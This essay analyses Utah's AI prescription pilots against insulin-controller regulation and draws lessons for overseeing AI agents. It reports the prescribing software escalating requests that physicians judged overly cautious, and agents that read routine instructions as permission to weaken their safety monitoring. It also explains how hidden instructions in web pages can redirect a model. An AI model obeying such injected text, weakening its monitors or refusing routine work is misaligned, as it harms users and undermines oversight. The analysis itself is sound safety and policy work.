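|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% required | Monthly random samples |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | Weekly samples |

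In Doctronic's first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommendations. That figure is biased in the software's favor because only disputed cases got a second opinion, and a second look at the approvals might have found mistakes too. The software escalated the other 28% of requests, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

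Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's requirement, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no figure for it.

About three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Finding no serious harm in 250 patients would be only mildly reassuring, because the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 83.

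The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. The state has made the second phase harder to reach, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Physicians must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance. The original list sorts drugs into at least nine classes, so if those are the groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions. The state also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026, and extending it required a new decision by the office.

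Doctors' groups objected to how the pilot began. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for continued physician oversight.

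### Physician agreement is not a glucose reading

Glucose readings show within a couple of hours whether an insulin controller's dose was about right. Doctronic's main measure is whether a physician agrees with the software, and the physician judges from the information the chatbot has gathered. If the chatbot doesn't ask about a symptom, or the patient forgets to mention a drug, the physician and the software can both approve the same bad renewal. Two dosing programs that share a faulty sensor can likewise agree on a wrong dose.

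The patient's existing health record would provide a second source. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to that record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better record requirements among the pilot's improvements. The slides also report that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. Matching that rate is a fair standard for a routine judgment, but it doesn't show whether patients stayed well.

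For most agents, even a measure like this is hard to find. A coding agent can run tests, which serve as a rough sensor, though code can pass every test and still contain a dangerous mistake. An agent that drafts a contract or answers a customer produces nothing that a sensor could read, and its mistakes may come to light months later. Companies can use substitutes, such as customer ratings, but meeting a target for a substitute may not improve the outcome that matters. In the trials of tight glucose control in intensive care, hospitals kept blood glucose close to its target and patients did no better.

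### A cap works best outside the model

The Nolla pilot has something close to a dose cap. The software can only choose among treatment plans that people approved beforehand, all of them applied to the skin. It must refuse or escalate cases such as severe acne, pregnancy and patients under 18. A bad recommendation could still irritate someone's skin or delay better treatment, but the software cannot order a dangerous pill.

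Developers can restrict agents in the same way by controlling which tools the agents can use. If a bank refuses any payment over $100, the limit holds whatever the agent decides, just as a separate safety program can cut an insulin dose without any information about how the controller calculated it.

Harm from an AI agent is harder to cap because the agent's actions have no common unit. Two units of insulin lower a given person's glucose by a roughly predictable amount, so a cap on units also limits harm. A limit of 50 emails a day offers much less protection, because a single email can disclose a company's entire customer list. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read private files and send messages can leak the files, although neither permission alone would allow it.

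The FDA's order on insulin controllers requires the manufacturer to show that it has adequately controlled every hazard and tested each control in the final design. A manufacturer can list the hazards of a device that only doses insulin, but nobody can do so with much confidence for an agent that may use any website. Applying the same requirement to such an agent would in practice force a company to reduce what the agent can access.

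### Inputs that someone wrote to deceive

Glucose sensors fail through drift, pressure on the sensor or drug interference, which occur regardless of how the controller will respond. An AI agent, however, reads text written by other people, some of whom may want to misuse the agent. A web page or email can contain hidden instructions that a language model may follow as if they came from its user.

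If a model makes a certain mistake in one of every 10,000 ordinary cases, a safety test with 1,000 cases will probably miss it. But an attacker who finds the wording that triggers the mistake can cause it every time, so the average error rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attack.

An outside team attacking Doctronic's system for the state or the company would look for this kind of weakness, and a third-party report did find potential vulnerabilities. The state's office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the release of controlled substances. The hard stops are the better protection because the people most likely to attack a prescribing system are not typical users. Patients can also lie to human doctors, but a trick that works on one doctor may fail on the next, while every copy of a model may have the same weakness.

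Insulin systems have had a mild version of this problem. Some wearers enter food they haven't eaten to get more insulin, and Medtronic's older pumps accepted radio commands from strangers. But a pump never has to interpret its limits. If the maximum basal rate is 4 units an hour, no wording can raise it to 5. Agents often receive their permissions in ordinary language, such as "clean up the old files", and the model has to infer what that allows, which makes these limits less binding than a pump's. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

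### Stopping, and finding out what happened

Doctronic's software refers cases outside its rules to a physician. This is a good fallback if the physician answers quickly. It is less safe if the answer is slow and the patient has only two tablets left, because suddenly stopping some of the drugs on the list, including certain antidepressants and blood-pressure drugs, can cause harm.

The effects of stopping vary much more among AI agents. An agent that only searches for information can stop safely at any time. One that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new, which could be worse than either finishing or never starting. The norepinephrine controller poses a similar problem, because a patient may not survive if the drug stops. Unlike an insulin dose, some of an agent's actions can be undone. Engineers can restore a deleted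 file from a backup, but they can't recall an email or a published secret.

In Utah's pilots that start new treatment, such as Nolla's, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report automatically pauses the autonomous mode across the whole program, and physicians go back to checking every case. Insulin devices had no such program-wide fallback. Medtronic recalled its broken pump rings more than three years after investigating them. An automatic pause removes the temptation to wait for more evidence, though someone must first notice the harm and connect it to the software.

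Logging carries over best to AI agents. Doctronic agreed to log every decision point in its system, and an agent's developer can record every tool the agent uses. To be useful after an accident, the log must also identify the model version and contain everything the model read. Even then, an investigator may not be able to reproduce the error, because many language models can give different answers to the same input. A model's written explanation of its choice is also weaker evidence than a dosing formula, whose result anyone can recalculate.

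### The name on the prescription

Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries the name of a licensed physician. The state says in its published answers that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the state will not enforce certain rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, provided that the physician relies on the software and doesn't deal directly with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, and companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. A pharmacist can use the name to find out whom to call, but can't assume from it that the physician examined the case or will face discipline if the software was wrong.

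While physicians review every case, their reviews can be checked. They questioned 9% of the recommended renewals at first, so they were not simply approving everything. It is less clear whether the nurses who followed nearly all of an insulin program's advice were judging it for themselves. Developers could plant bad requests to test whether the people who approve an agent's actions are reviewing them.

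The later stages depend on sampling, which finds common errors more easily than rare ones. Suppose a system handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000, or 10 a month. A 5% sample will contain one of these mistakes every two months on average, and the reviewer still has to recognize it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they do today, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). At that scale, a physician could look closely at very few of the cases handled under their name.

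### Evidence that a new version can cancel

Trials of insulin controllers tested software that mostly stayed the same afterwards. When DEKA rewrote Tidepool's code, it had to show that the two versions gave matching doses. Developers of AI agents may replace the underlying model several times a year, and the new model can behave differently in cases where the old one was reliable.

In its agreement, Utah expects Doctronic to keep improving its system using clinical outcomes, but the agreement doesn't restart the count of reviewed patients when the software changes. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more drugs where it had been too cautious. That would probably help patients who had to wait unnecessarily. But a system that approves more requests may also approve more bad ones, so the 91% agreement rate would no longer describe it.

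A company's earlier tests may also provide little evidence of how its software will perform on a new task. Doctronic's proposal cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The figure for renewals was lower, although the two figures measure different things.

Staging can also fail across a whole program. In September 2026, Nolla launched software that starts new treatment, although Doctronic's renewals were still in their first phase a month earlier. The choice was defensible because acne cream is safer than many of the drugs Doctronic renews. But Utah allowed an AI system to begin treatment before renewals had succeeded without prior review. FDA skipped a step in much the same way when it approved the 670G.

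### Who may let an AI system prescribe?

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Law professor Sara Gerke asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether FDA had to review it before the pilot began. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press (via ABC News) whether they had sought FDA's permission. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

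The FDA requires clinical data and a study of users before it clears an app that calculates insulin doses from sensor readings, yet a chatbot that renews a blood thinner for 90 days started under a state contract. The chatbot repeats a dose that a clinician chose, which is a real difference, but deciding that the dose is still safe is also a medical judgment.

Representative David Schweikert introduced the federal Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. It would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if both the state and FDA had authorized it, so a waiver like Utah's would not be enough. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and Texas and Wyoming are among the states waiving rules for AI. Utah's slides for its medical board list other options, including a supervised "digital residency" after FDA has evaluated the system's training, and checks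 throughout the model's life for changes in its behavior.

Federal rules for learning algorithms that dose drugs are also incomplete. The FDA has cleared insulin controllers that adapt to their wearers, but for machine learning in closed-loop devices generally, it discusses each case with developers instead of making specific recommendations. This works when a few companies submit a few devices, but Utah alone had about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate, according to the slides.

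### Scales of autonomy for agents

Researchers have proposed scales for AI agents that resemble the progression from sensor-augmented pumps to "set-and-forget" systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A nurse who confirms each insulin dose would be an approver, and a sleeping Control-IQ wearer would be at most an observer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much the software controls, from processing a single request up to writing and running its own code, and argues that developers should not build the highest level.

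Neither scale takes its levels from medical devices, so the comparison is an inference. It suggests that an agent's level of autonomy is not enough information to decide whether to grant it permission. An agent that reorders printer paper and one that renews a blood thinner prescription could both run with the user as observer. The FDA separated controllers that may only withhold insulin from those that may also add it, because the two can do different kinds of harm. A useful permit for an agent would likewise name the actions it may take, as well as the human's role.

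Feng and colleagues come closer to this with "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may run, given its model, tools and surroundings. If a certificate covers a particular model, replacing that model should require a new certificate.

### Two objections

An insulin pump controls one number with one drug, whereas a general agent may face situations its developers never imagined. Some readers will conclude that we can learn nothing about agents from the pump. They are right about test results, since a record of safe nights on Control-IQ, however long, doesn't make it more likely that an agent will handle a company's accounts properly.

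But much of what went wrong with insulin devices had little to do with the dosing formula. Tubing leaked, an app ignored a decimal point, a safety check stopped insulin delivery while people were asleep, and users worked around limits that frustrated them. Agents will also depend on other companies' software and on people who stop paying attention. A more general system adds new ways to fail without removing these. The objection does limit the precedent, which supports giving an agent a specific job with restricted tools, as Nolla did, but offers almost no support for giving an agent broad authority because it has done well at several narrow jobs.

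The other objection is that approval in stages takes too long. People with diabetes built their own closed loops because they faced dangerous nights while companies and regulators worked, and Tidepool's version of one such system then spent more than two years under review. Delay can also harm patients in Utah, who may run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

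This is a good argument against slow stages, but a weaker one against any stages at all. Most adults who built their own systems accepted the risk for themselves and could watch their own glucose. A company that deploys an agent often puts the risk on customers or strangers who never agreed to it. Staging can also be fast. The FDA approved the 670G within four months of Medtronic's application, and physicians could check Doctronic's first 250 patients within weeks if enough people signed up.

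When models change faster than anyone can study them, a one-year trial may end after the developer has retired the model it tested. Developers could rerun a fixed set of test cases, including attacks, on each new version and return to full human review if the results got worse. For these tests to replace part of a trial, developers would have to show that they predict what happens with real users, as Medtronic did when it compared its virtual patients with people in its clinical studies.
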